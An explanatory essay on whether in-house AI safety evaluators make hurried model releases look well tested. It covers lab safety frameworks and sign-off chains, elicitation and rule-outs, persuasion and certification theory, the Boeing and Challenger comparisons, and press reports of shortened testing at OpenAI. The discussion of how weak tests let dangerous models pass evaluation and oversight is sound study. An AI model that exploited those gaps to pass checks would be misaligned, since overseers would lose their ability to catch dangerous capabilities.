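# Do in-house safety evaluators lend credibility to rushed AI releases?

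## How in-house evaluators take part in a release decision

AI companies test their most capable models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, mostly using their own employees. An in-house evaluation team checks whether a new model could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer network, and it reports to the people who decide on release. The company usually publishes the results when it releases the model. Government institutes and outside specialists also test some models, but the companies still do much of the work themselves, as Business Standard reported in November 2026.

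Critics argue that in-house evaluators make hurried releases look well tested, and that companies can use the test results to boast about how powerful their models are. Defenders answer that the findings inform decisions and have stopped releases, and that a company without such a team would release models just as fast. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of who does what before a release.

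### Tests, thresholds and system cards

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could enable severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. They include practical matters such as troubleshooting a laboratory process, and whether the model can use tools directly, for instance to order precursor materials online.

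Simply asking a model a question often doesn't reveal all it can do, and a model with safety training may refuse to answer. Evaluators therefore spend much of their effort on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best through prompts, tools, extra computation or further training. OpenAI aims to test a version that almost never refuses, at its highest settings, inside the best available scaffold (software that gives a model tools and memory and lets it work in many steps). The company still treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound, because people outside will keep finding better techniques. Success on a test is good evidence that the model has an ability, but failure shows only that these testers did not bring it out with the tools and time they had.

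A company sets out what follows from an evaluation score in its safety framework, a written policy saying which capabilities call for which safeguards. OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold in biology if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards in place before it deploys the model. At the Critical threshold, where a model could for example enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI must already have safeguards in place during development. Astra became the first OpenAI model at that level in September 2026, when the company classified it as Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*.

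A rule-out is a finding that a model does not reach a threshold. It has commercial value because it spares the company the heavier safeguards that the threshold would require. It is also harder to establish than a finding that the model does reach the threshold, because it rests on what the testers failed to elicit.

AI companies wrote their frontier safety frameworks voluntarily, and lawmakers have since built on them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies with one. They note that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation of it. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must give theirs to the EU AI Office.

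The public mostly sees the evaluators' work in a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 runs to more than 200 pages. It covers the release decision and ordinary benchmarks first, then misuse and alignment, and the detailed dangerous-capability results start on page 167. Anthropic ran all the evaluations itself except where it names outside testers.

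### One decision, from snapshot to sign-off

The Opus 4.6 card also contains an unusually clear account of how the company reached its decision in February 2026.

Evaluators began testing before the model was finished, using several snapshots, which are saved versions of a model from different points in training. Some had been through broad safety training, others were "helpful-only" versions without safeguards, and the last was the final candidate for release. Some snapshots did better in biology and others in cybersecurity or autonomous work, so Anthropic counted the highest score any of them achieved. The testing window, meaning the time between receiving a model close to its final form and the release decision, is only part of the time evaluators have, which complicates arguments about haste. Early snapshots let evaluators debug their tests and watch trends, but they cannot learn from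 these snapshots what the last stretch of training added.

When Anthropic was deciding whether to release Opus 4.6, three specialist teams, Bio, Cyber and a newly formed group called Takeoff Intel, summarized their findings in a report. A separate team, Alignment Stress Testing, reviewed and criticized it. The report and critique then went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out Anthropic's safety framework. Meanwhile, more evidence came in from automated tests, outside assessments and uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. Anthropic consulted external experts on the final results, Takeoff Intel issued a final report, and the stress testers commented again. The two officers decided that Opus 4.6 could be released under AI Safety Level 3, one of the sets of safeguards that Anthropic matched to levels of capability.

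That sign-off depended on ruling out two capabilities, and neither case was clear-cut. The first was the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level ..." Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the benchmark scores below which the company could easily have ruled this out, so Anthropic relied instead on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could do the job with current or near-future scaffolding, though some felt that a powerful enough scaffold would bring it close. The second concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an expert uplift trial, the model still made critical errors that led to unworkable protocols, and Anthropic judged that it fell short of the threshold while admitting to substantial uncertainty. The policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, although the model had saturated all the company's current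 tests for them.

By this stage the evaluators were giving expert opinion as much as measurements. That may have been the best evidence available, but outsiders cannot repeat a survey of Anthropic's staff the way they can repeat a benchmark. The company partly hedged by preparing a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, the kind its policy would require if the model had crossed the research threshold. It published the report on February 10, after the launch.

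Anthropic has since changed the procedure. It issued a substantially different version of its policy on February 24, 2026, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI. The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July and centers on Risk Reports. Every three to six months, staff experts draft a report covering all the models then in public use, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. A new model gets its own risk analysis at release only if it is significantly more capable than those the company has already analyzed.

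The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board. The board and the Trust must give explicit approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the dangers that other companies' models already pose.

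### The chains at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI places a committee between its evaluators and the executive who decides. Under the 2025 framework, test results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group can determine whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an outside assessment. It also judges whether the planned safeguards are enough. It then sends its recommendation to the chief executive or their designee, who decides whether to go ahead.

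The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them. OpenAI says explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster." A safety committee of the board, which ranks above the chief executive, can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

The first step in this chain came into dispute in August 2026, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson told TNW that the leads for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). Nobody disputes that senior staff now lead the work subject by subject, but it remains unclear who combines their assessments into one view of a model before release.

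The rules are also changing. In May, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, still referred readers to the 2025 framework for details of who governs deployment. By August, OpenAI was rewriting the 2025 framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a safety review before a model advances to each stage, with determinations that "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Under the 2025 framework, the group received a report on every covered model. The new wording is looser and could allow decisions that the group never sees.

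Google DeepMind's path from evaluation to release decision is harder to trace. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), evaluators run "early warning evaluations" to see how close a model is to a Critical Capability Level, the company's term for an ability that could bring severe harm without safeguards. An alert threshold below that level is meant to give Google time to prepare a response. If a model reaches the level, Google must support release with a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and "the appropriate governance function" must agree before external deployment. Google does not identify that function. The framework's one-paragraph section on governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures. An outsider cannot tell from the framework how much influence evaluators have.

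None of these documents gives evaluators a veto. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly hold the power to stop a release, and the policy's procedures don't cover what happens if they disagree. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee holds that power, as does the board. Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, adapted largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found it generally unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto, and only Anthropic documented an executive risk officer in any detail. They graded earlier versions of these documents, and a company's practice may be better or worse than its written policy.

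Evaluators without a veto can still delay a release by reporting that a test is unfinished or by declining to support a finding that the model is below a threshold. Their influence depends on how the company treats an inconclusive result. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. Such a rule gives executives a reason to allow testers more time, because unresolved doubt counts against the model. But its 2025 framework also lets the Safety Advisory Group recommend no further action when a model's automated scores stay below preset marks, so a weak test would go through without anyone having to defend it.

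Companies do sometimes slow down. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after a security incident and early evidence about Astra's hacking ability, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). TNW noted that OpenAI had not disclosed who made the decision.

### The legitimation claim and the hype claim

Legitimation means making a decision more acceptable to others than the evidence behind it warrants. Critics who accuse evaluators of doing this for a rushed release are making a claim with four links:

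1. The testing window was short.
2. The short window weakened the finding.
3. The published account conveyed more assurance than the test supported.
4. Someone relied on that account, so that the release came sooner or met less scrutiny.

The evaluation window runs from when the evaluators receive a nearly final snapshot to when the executives decide on the release. Company records and the people involved are the best sources for these dates. Whether the window was too short also depends on the tests. A week might be ample for rerunning automated tests on a slightly changed model but far too short for a trial with human participants.

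Evidence that an evaluation was rushed does not prove that the rush affected its finding. A model far below a threshold would probably still be below it after another month of testing. Someone could check by testing the same model again with more time or better elicitation and seeing whether the result crosses the threshold. In one automated evaluation described in the Opus 4.6 system card, an experimental scaffold more than doubled the performance that Anthropic got from its standard one. This shows how much elicitation can change a score, but not that extra days of testing would have changed the conclusion that the model was below the threshold.

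Showing that a published account overstated the case requires comparing it with what the testers knew. If the account was candid, the criticism fails at this point, however rushed the work was. The Opus 4.6 card is an awkward example for critics, because Anthropic disclosed time pressure on its evaluators and called its weapons rule-out less clear than it would like. But the abstract describes a "well-aligned model" and leaves out the doubts about the rule-outs, which begin on page 13, so readers who stop early will get a different impression.

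Reliance is probably the hardest link to prove, because it depends on what would have happened without the evaluation. If a chief executive or board member relied on it, the evidence is in the company's internal decisions. For a regulator, customer or journalist, the evidence is in what they wrote, bought or chose not to investigate. The defenders' argument about speed applies if the company would have released its model on the same day without any tests. In that case the evaluators did not speed up the release, and critics would have to show that the results reduced outside scrutiny.

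Each link needs its own evidence. Testimony from ten evaluators that they had too little time would not show that any regulator was reassured by their results. If a link fails, there may still be other grounds for criticism. For example, a rushed test is a poor test even if the company reports it frankly.

The hype claim is that elicitation results become advertising. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic reported a score of about 100 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, with 30 attempts allowed at each. To the company's evaluators, this meant that the test could no longer track progress, but a customer shopping for a security tool could read the same score as a recommendation. Supporting the claim would require tracing such scores from evaluators' reports into marketing, investor material or news coverage, separating them from benchmarks that a company would publish anyway, and finding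 some sign that they impressed audiences.

This complaint applies even when testers have enough time, and more time could make it worse. Critics who worry about legitimation fear that hurried testers will miss what a model can do. Longer tests and better elicitation would help with that, but they would also tend to give the company higher scores to quote.

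## Theory: how a weak test can still reassure

When evaluators find no dangerous ability in a model, either the model lacks one or they missed it. How much a clean result should reassure people depends on how likely the test was to find a dangerous ability if the model had one. Economists and sociologists have described several ways people come to trust a result more than they should, often without any dishonesty. They have also given reasons why an imperfect test can be much better than none.

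### What a clean result is worth

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose one new model in ten has a dangerous ability, and evaluators need 60 days on average to find it. That average is consistent with a report that GPT-4's concerning abilities emerged after two months. If each further day of searching is as likely to succeed as the last, the chance of finding the ability within t days is 1 − exp(−t/60), or 11% in a week and 95% in 180 days.

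Bayes' rule gives the risk that remains after a clean result. Before the test, the odds that the model is dangerous are 1 to 9. A clean result multiplies those odds by exp(−t/60), the chance that a dangerous model passes the test.

| Length of test | Chance of finding a dangerous ability | Risk left after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 11% | 9.0% |
| 45 days | 53% | 5.0% |
| 7 days, with testers ten times faster | 69% | 3.3% |
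| 180 days | 95% | 0.55% |

A clean week barely lowers the risk from its starting point of 10%. A reader who assumes the week-long test is as powerful as the 180-day test will put the risk at 0.55%, when it is about 16 times higher. The reader can make this mistake even if the company reports the result accurately and gives the dates, because the reader doesn't know how long such abilities take to find, and the evaluators may not know either.

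If automation makes testers ten times faster, a week of testing that finds no problems leaves a risk of 3.3%, the same as 70 days at the old speed. So a short testing window doesn't by itself show that a test was weak. But the gain applies only to work that automation speeds up, which may not include trials with human participants.

The average search time can also be misleading. Suppose half of all dangerous abilities take an average of two days to find and the other half take 118. The overall average is still 60 days, but a week of testing now catches 51% of the dangerous models, and 180 days catches only 89%. A company that mostly worries about abilities that are easy to find could reasonably defend a short test. If it worries about abilities that emerge only with a clever scaffold or a new prompting method, even six months may not be enough.

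### When the developer designs the test

The reader in the illustration misjudged the test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that whoever designs a test can also sway a reader who makes no mistakes.

"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor facing a judge who knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without further evidence she acquits everyone. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report whatever the investigation finds. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions for only the guilty 30%. The prosecutor gets more convictions from a less accurate one that, among 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is then as likely to be guilty as innocent, which is just enough for the judge to convict.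 She convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

The judge is right 70 times in 100 with the prosecutor's investigation, the same as if she had no investigation and acquitted everyone. A perfect investigation would have made her right every time.

The same reasoning applies to the illustration with AI models. Suppose a regulator allows a release only if the risk is 5% or less, so it would block a model with a starting risk of 10%. A developer that chooses the length of the test and reports the result honestly does best by testing for about 45 days. A clean result then lowers the risk to 5%, and about 95% of models pass, including nearly half of the dangerous ones. With 180 days of testing, only about 90% would pass.

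The prosecutor's best investigation never clears a guilty defendant, so a finding of innocence, which the prosecutor doesn't want, is always correct, and only the finding of guilt he wants can be wrong. Tests for dangerous abilities tend to work the same way, whether or not anyone intends it, because failing to elicit an ability proves less than eliciting it.

The theory can't explain why a very weak test would change a well-informed reader's decision. A week of testing would leave the risk at 9%, and a regulator who understood that would still block the release. A developer facing well-informed readers therefore has reason to make its tests just good enough to persuade them. A much weaker test can reassure only people who don't know how weak it is, or who would have accepted the risk anyway. Critics who say that very short tests legitimize releases need to show that readers don't know how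 weak those tests are.

Whether the theory fits AI developers depends largely on what outsiders can see. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that both sides start with the same beliefs, that the reader knows the design of the test, and that the tester can't hide or distort the result. They consider these assumptions a reasonable approximation for clinical trials, whose designs researchers must register before enrolling anyone. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, give the related example of a drug company choosing which animal tests to run first. Kamenica (2019) notes that the outcomes are the same even if the tester reveals only some of its findings, as long as it first chooses publicly how much to learn and others can verify what it reveals.

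AI developers commit themselves less firmly than this. A safety framework sets thresholds in advance, but a developer can revise its tests after seeing how early snapshots perform, and readers know only what the system card discloses about the design. The persuasion can also come from executives rather than evaluators, because executives set the deadline and budget that limit how strong the test can be. An evaluator who is completely honest and has no wish to see the model released can still carry out a test that executives have made too short.

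### What certifiers choose to reveal

Economists have also studied companies paid to vouch for other people's products. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) found that, under certain conditions, a certifier with no competitors does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard, and can still take a large share of the gains from trade.

*Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) describes an extreme version, in which the certificate contains no information. The certifier offers every seller the same certificate, at a price equal to what buyers would pay for a product of average quality. Buyers assume that any seller without one has the worst possible product. Every seller except the very worst therefore buys the certificate, and the certifier collects all the profit. Buyers who see the certificate learn only that the product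 is about average, which they already believed.

Lizzeri's model doesn't describe an in-house evaluator very well. His certifier chooses its own disclosure policy and profits from the sellers who want its approval, whereas an evaluator earns a salary from a single developer, which decides what to publish. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points to another difference. Producers have no reason to bribe a certifier that reveals almost nothing, so Lizzeri's result holds even if the certifier is corruptible. But when certificates have to reward producers for investing in quality, they must carry real information, which makes influencing the certifier worthwhile. An evaluator on the developer's payroll is closer to this second case.

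Celik and Strausz also distinguish between revealing what a seller already knows and discovering facts that nobody knew. They find that a profit-maximizing certifier reveals as much as it can of what sellers know but limits discovery. If it gave weak sellers more informative certificates, strong sellers would be tempted to pose as weak ones, and the certifier would have to leave the strong sellers more of the profit to prevent this. Dangerous-capability evaluations are mostly discovery, because developers don't know everything their models can do. The pricing problem does not arise inside an AI company, but a developer may have a different reason to limit discovery, since a new finding can oblige it to add expensive safeguards.

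Two parts of this theory carry over. First, if buyers take the absence of a certificate as a bad sign, companies will want to publish a system card even when it contains little, and readers will soon learn almost nothing from the fact that one exists. Second, a simple pass is appealing. Harbaugh and Rasmusen note in *Coarse Grades* that product certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratory typically keep exact test results confidential and give only a pass or fail. A rule-out is just as coarse, although a 200-page system card gives patient readers far more information. Lizzeri also showed that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure, but an in-house team faces no such competition unless outsiders can test the same model.

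### Procedures that people take on trust

Economic models of persuasion usually involve readers who think carefully about what a result means, while sociologists have been more interested in people who don't ask what it means.

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organizations often adopt departments and procedures because society regards them as proper, which brings legitimacy and resources whether or not the work improves. But these procedures can get in the way of the work, and close inspection would expose the mismatch. Organizations therefore "decouple" the two. They keep the formal structure for outsiders, let the work proceed by its own rules, and avoid measuring how well the two match. Meyer and Rowan's examples include hospitals that treat patients but try to ignore data on cure rates.

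The assumption that everyone is acting in good faith holds such an organization together. Outsiders such as boards of trustees, government agencies and accrediting bodies help maintain it by accepting credentials and official categories at face value, partly because real inspection would be disruptive. Meyer and Rowan insist that the resulting confidence is "in no way fraudulent" and may even bring out people's best efforts. On this view, the sincerity of evaluators does not answer the charge that they lend credibility to rushed releases, because the process works best when the people in it are sincere.

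In-house evaluation resembles these cases in some respects. Outsiders find it hard to judge the quality of a finding that a model is not dangerous. Meyer and Rowan also expected organizations to adopt safety programs as laws and public opinion came to demand them, and to look alike on paper while differing in practice. California's requirement that large developers publish a safety framework is one such demand.

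In other respects the theory fits AI companies poorly. The organizations Meyer and Rowan describe avoid evaluation, whereas AI companies employ people to do it and sometimes publish awkward results, as Anthropic did when Opus 4.6 saturated its cyberattack tests. Outsiders can also examine a model once it is on the market. Meyer and Rowan contrast schools with car manufacturers, whose products customers and governments can inspect and discredit one by one. An AI model is more like a car, although few customers are equipped to test one for bioweapons knowledge.

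Proving that a company has decoupled its evaluations from its decisions would take evidence that the results make no difference, such as records showing that executives set the release date and safeguards before testing and would have kept to them whatever the tests found. The length of the testing window isn't enough to settle the question either way.

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, made a related argument about audits in *The Audit Society* (1997). In his view, auditing had spread through British public life with little evidence that it achieved its aims. Auditors often checked an organization's control systems instead of the work those systems were supposed to control, and organizations learned to produce records that auditors could check. Power called this a ritual of verification, which comforted distant readers without telling them much about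 quality.

A dangerous-capability evaluation is different, because it tests the model itself. Power's argument applies better to the review of that evaluation, when a reviewer or board member confirms that the company ran the required tests, wrote the report and collected the signatures. A company could pass that check with the week-long test from the illustration. Power's auditors also owed much of their authority to their formal independence. In-house evaluators lack it, so readers who remember that the company employs them should take less comfort from their work. Power (2021) has since concluded, in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, that accounting and auditing are not inherently destructive of value and may add to it.

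### Why an imperfect test can still help

Defenders can start from the same illustration. Among 1,000 models, 100 would be dangerous, and a week of testing would expose about 11 that the company would otherwise miss. In general, people who understand how a test works and are free to ignore it can't expect to do worse by seeing the result. The harm in the illustration comes from the reader's overconfidence, which a company can address by reporting how long it searched and how likely it was to find anything. Abolishing the test would also remove the overconfidence, but the company would lose those 11 discoveries.

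Tests can also improve the product. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic certification and provision of quality*, found that a certifier gives buyers better information, which gives the seller more reason to provide good quality. Quality is higher than it would be without a certifier, but lower than if buyers knew everything. For an AI company, the equivalent would be building stronger safeguards because evaluators will attack them and publish the results.

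Publishing results puts pressure on companies that stay silent. Asseyer and Weksler trace this "unraveling" argument to economists writing between 1978 and 1981. The seller with the best results discloses them to avoid being taken for average. The next best then has the same reason to disclose, and so on, until buyers assume the worst of any seller who discloses nothing. Stahl and Strausz (2017) similarly argue that when sellers choose whether to seek a certificate, buyers learn something even from the lack of one. An AI company that suddenly stopped publishing its biological evaluations would invite questions that a company without evaluators never faces.

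The process can break down, however. Bertomeu and Marinovic (2011), in *Disclosure of Hard vs. Soft Information*, studied managers who can have some facts about their company certified but must ask investors to trust their other claims. They found that some certifiable facts may stay hidden even when certification is free, and that untruthful managers are more likely than truthful ones to have facts certified. A company with impressive benchmark results and doubtful judgments elsewhere might behave the same way.

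Perhaps the best argument for in-house testing is that it makes bad news hard to ignore. A company that publishes a threshold has told regulators, employees and customers in advance what ought to worry them. If its evaluators then report in writing that a model has crossed the threshold, executives can't later claim ignorance, and anyone who overrules the finding does so on the record. California's SB 53 adds the threat of a fine. None of this requires evaluators to have a veto. But it also gives the company a reason not to search too hard, because a weak test leaves a cleaner record. Which incentive is stronger probably depends on whether outsiders can later find a dangerous ability in the model and ask why the company missed it.

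### If the release would have happened anyway

Defenders also argue that evaluators can't be responsible for a release that would have gone ahead without them. Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory includes a version of this argument, in which the tester gains nothing by persuading a reader who would already do what the tester wants. In the illustration, a regulator willing to accept a 10% risk would allow every model untested, so a clean result wouldn't change its decision.

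This is a strong argument, but only about the release date. The chief executive may have decided while a regulator, a hospital or a bank has not, and a clean result could still affect how soon a cautious customer starts using the model.

What would happen without evaluators also depends on how many are missing. If one resigns, the company can usually hire another, so the loss would probably change little. If the whole team disappeared, the company could not itself run the tests its framework requires before release, so it would have to delay, hire outsiders or break its published policy. If no AI company had ever employed evaluators, such frameworks might not exist.

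This makes it hard to defend evaluators on both grounds at once. If a company takes its framework seriously enough for a bad result to stop a release, then a good result helps to permit one, and the evaluators share responsibility for that. If the company would release the model regardless, a bad result wouldn't stop it. A defender can respond that companies ignore missing tests but not alarming results, or that competition would force a release in ordinary cases but a serious finding would still change minds. Either could be true of a particular company, but both are claims about how its executives behave, which need evidence from outside the theory.

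### The comparisons with Boeing and Challenger

Critics of in-house evaluation can point to the Boeing 737 MAX. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in March 2017, and it entered passenger service two months later. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee, blamed poor technical assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's managers and weak oversight by the FAA. Both Boeing and the FAA had suggested that the certification complied with the rules. The committee said that two crashes of a compliant airplane showed that the rules themselves were flawed.

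Boeing's own employees did part of the certification work. AirInsight, quoting the committee's report, describes "authorized representatives", Boeing staff who could act for the FAA in checking that designs met its requirements. The committee found several cases in which they failed to pass on important safety information. In some instances, according to Business Jet Traveler, a representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not relay them to the FAA, and the company made no adequate design changes. Direct government review also failed when FAA managers overruled their technical experts at Boeing's request, as Axios reported in *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

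At both Boeing and AI companies, employees checked their employer's product under commercial pressure, and outsiders relied on the outcome. But Boeing's representatives exercised authority that the FAA had delegated to them, and the aircraft could not carry passengers without certification, so reliance is easy to establish. The findings of AI evaluators carry no such official authority. Boeing's failures also differed from those of a weak test. Some people at Boeing already knew about the concerns, but the information didn't reach the regulator, and another month of testing would not have fixed that. For AI companies, the lesson is more about whether evaluators can take a concern outside the company than about how many days they get.

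The Challenger launch is a closer match for pressure on a single decision. The space shuttle broke apart shortly after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry, reported that year that on the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had advised against it. They feared that cold would stop the rubber seals in the rocket joints from working. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers reversed it and signed a recommendation to launch. The senior officials who made the final decision did not know that the engineers had objected.

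Thiokol's sign-off on the Challenger launch carried more assurance than the experts behind it were willing to give. Some Thiokol staff told the commission that they had felt obliged to prove the launch unsafe, when normally they had to prove it safe. A similar reversal could happen at an AI company if executives treat an inconclusive evaluation as permission to proceed. OpenAI sometimes counts such doubt against the model, which guards against this.

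Engineers had noticed the danger before the Challenger launch and argued about it for hours, with incomplete data from earlier flights, so the comparison fails as an example of a rushed test that missed a danger. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that engineers and managers had seen damage to the seals on flight after flight and had gradually come to regard it as acceptable, while following NASA's procedures. She disputed the idea that managers had knowingly gambled with safety to keep to a schedule. An AI company could drift in the same way if each new model came slightly closer to a threshold and nothing bad happened. Extra testing time would do little to prevent this if the people reading the results had already grown used to them.

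Neither inquiry shows how often this kind of arrangement works, because both began with a disaster. The House committee itself noted that aviation safety had advanced significantly in the two decades before the crashes. Aircraft and shuttles also fail visibly, and investigators can recover the wreckage and trace the cause. If someone misuses an AI model that passed a weak test, investigators may find it much harder to establish that the harm would not have happened without the model.

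## Testimony from evaluators and other insiders

The Boeing and Challenger investigators could question witnesses and obtain internal records. People outside AI companies who want to know how those companies test models under a deadline have mostly had to rely on sources who talked to reporters, often anonymously. Four news reports describe shortened tests in some detail. The two from 2024 are about OpenAI's staff, the 2025 report covers both staff and outside testers, and the 2026 report seems to be mainly about outside testers.

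### GPT-4o and the launch party

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported on OpenAI's safety testing of GPT-4o, which the company had launched in May. The model was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the new tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before testing had even begun, and the testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees.

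The party proves little by itself, because employees expected the model to pass and a company can reasonably plan a celebration on that basis. It matters more whether a bad result could still have changed anything. A representative of the Preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, told the Post he had realized that time would be tight and had raised the problem in April with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He said they agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested.

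His team also held dry runs in the weeks before launch so it could start testing as soon as the model arrived. It had human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyze the results.

If this account is right, executives had fixed the launch date but not which version they would launch. The tests could have changed that choice, which suggests they were not only for show. But the fallback gave evaluators with doubts no extra time. They could either clear the new version within the week or release the old one.

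The representative said the week had been enough to complete the tests, but he acknowledged that the timing was "squeezed" and that the team was rethinking its whole approach. Both statements can be true, since a bad process can produce a sound finding. But his admission is stronger evidence than his assurance, because it embarrassed his employer, whereas anyone who has carried out a test has a reason to call it adequate.

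OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners" but recognized that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future. By then both sides agreed that the tests had been hurried but disagreed about whether the rush had weakened them.

Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) gave a harsher account in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI*, a Fortune article based on interviews with current and former employees and others who knew the company. One source said that safety teams had nine days to assess GPT-4o and worked more than 20 hours a day. The teams pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches over the objections of commercial teams, but this time she said the date could not change. OpenAI wanted to present GPT-4o on May 13, the day before Google's developer conference.

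The two accounts also differ on whether the evaluators finished. The Preparedness representative said they completed the tests, while Fortune's source said OpenAI had not fully finished or verified its safety testing by launch, although the preliminary assessment was that the model was safe. Both could be right if the representative meant only the dangerous-capability tests. Outsiders had no document to check at the time because OpenAI published the system card only after launch.

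Fortune's source also claimed that a researcher later found GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion, the ability to change people's views or get them to act. OpenAI replied that the later tests had a methodological flaw and that its original "medium" rating was correct. It added that hundreds of millions of people had since used the model safely, which is better evidence about ordinary use than about rare, deliberate misuse. The source's claim comes closer than any other testimony to showing that a hurried evaluation reached the wrong answer. But it rests on one anonymous person, and outsiders can't tell who was right without details of the disputed tests.

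### OpenAI's reasoning models

Sources told Kahn and colleagues about a similar dispute over o1, a model trained to reason at length, which OpenAI released in preview in September 2024. Some staff thought it was too inconsistent and not safe enough, but leaders overruled the objections, according to one source. OpenAI answered these doubts by pointing to its evaluators' work, in a statement from Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, members of its board's safety committee, who said the release had "demonstrated rigorous evaluations". Critics would call this legitimation, but they would still have to show that the evaluations were weaker than Kolter and Nakasone suggested.

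*Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) transcribes an April 2025 Financial Times article in which eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said it had become less thorough. According to the article, staff and outside groups had recently been given only days to evaluate new models, down from several months. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months, and one of them said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. When the article was published, OpenAI hoped to release o3, its next reasoning model, as early as the following week, and some testers had less than a week for their checks. One person testing o3 called the approach "reckless."

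OpenAI replied that automation and other efficiencies had shortened its tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Shorter tests could in principle be just as thorough, but testers with a week would have to work about 26 times as fast to match six months of the same work, and OpenAI gave no figure for the speedup in its reply.

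Six months may also be a misleading baseline. The Post reported that OpenAI's own evaluators had only a week to test GPT-4o, a year before the Financial Times article. Outside testers' time did not fall steadily either. According to published figures that miclchen collected with Claude's help and spot-checked for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had six days with o1-preview and seven with an early snapshot of GPT-4.5, but about three weeks for its work on o3. TechCrunch clarified in a note to its own coverage, reprinted by All Global News as *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, that METR did not mean it had less time for o3 than for o1.

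The claim that other testers had less than a week could be true even though METR had three. But the Financial Times did not say how many of those testers were employees. That matters because employees may have already worked with earlier snapshots for months, while outsiders may have been seeing the model for the first time.

The article also reported that OpenAI ran safety tests on model snapshots that it updated before release. A former member of its technical staff called this bad practice. OpenAI said the snapshots were "basically identical" to the released models. In the o1 system card, it had disclosed that its Preparedness tests and external red teaming used a near-final snapshot. It judged that the results still applied because later training had brought only incremental improvements, such as better instruction following. That judgment seems reasonable for a model far below a threshold,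 but less so for one close to it.

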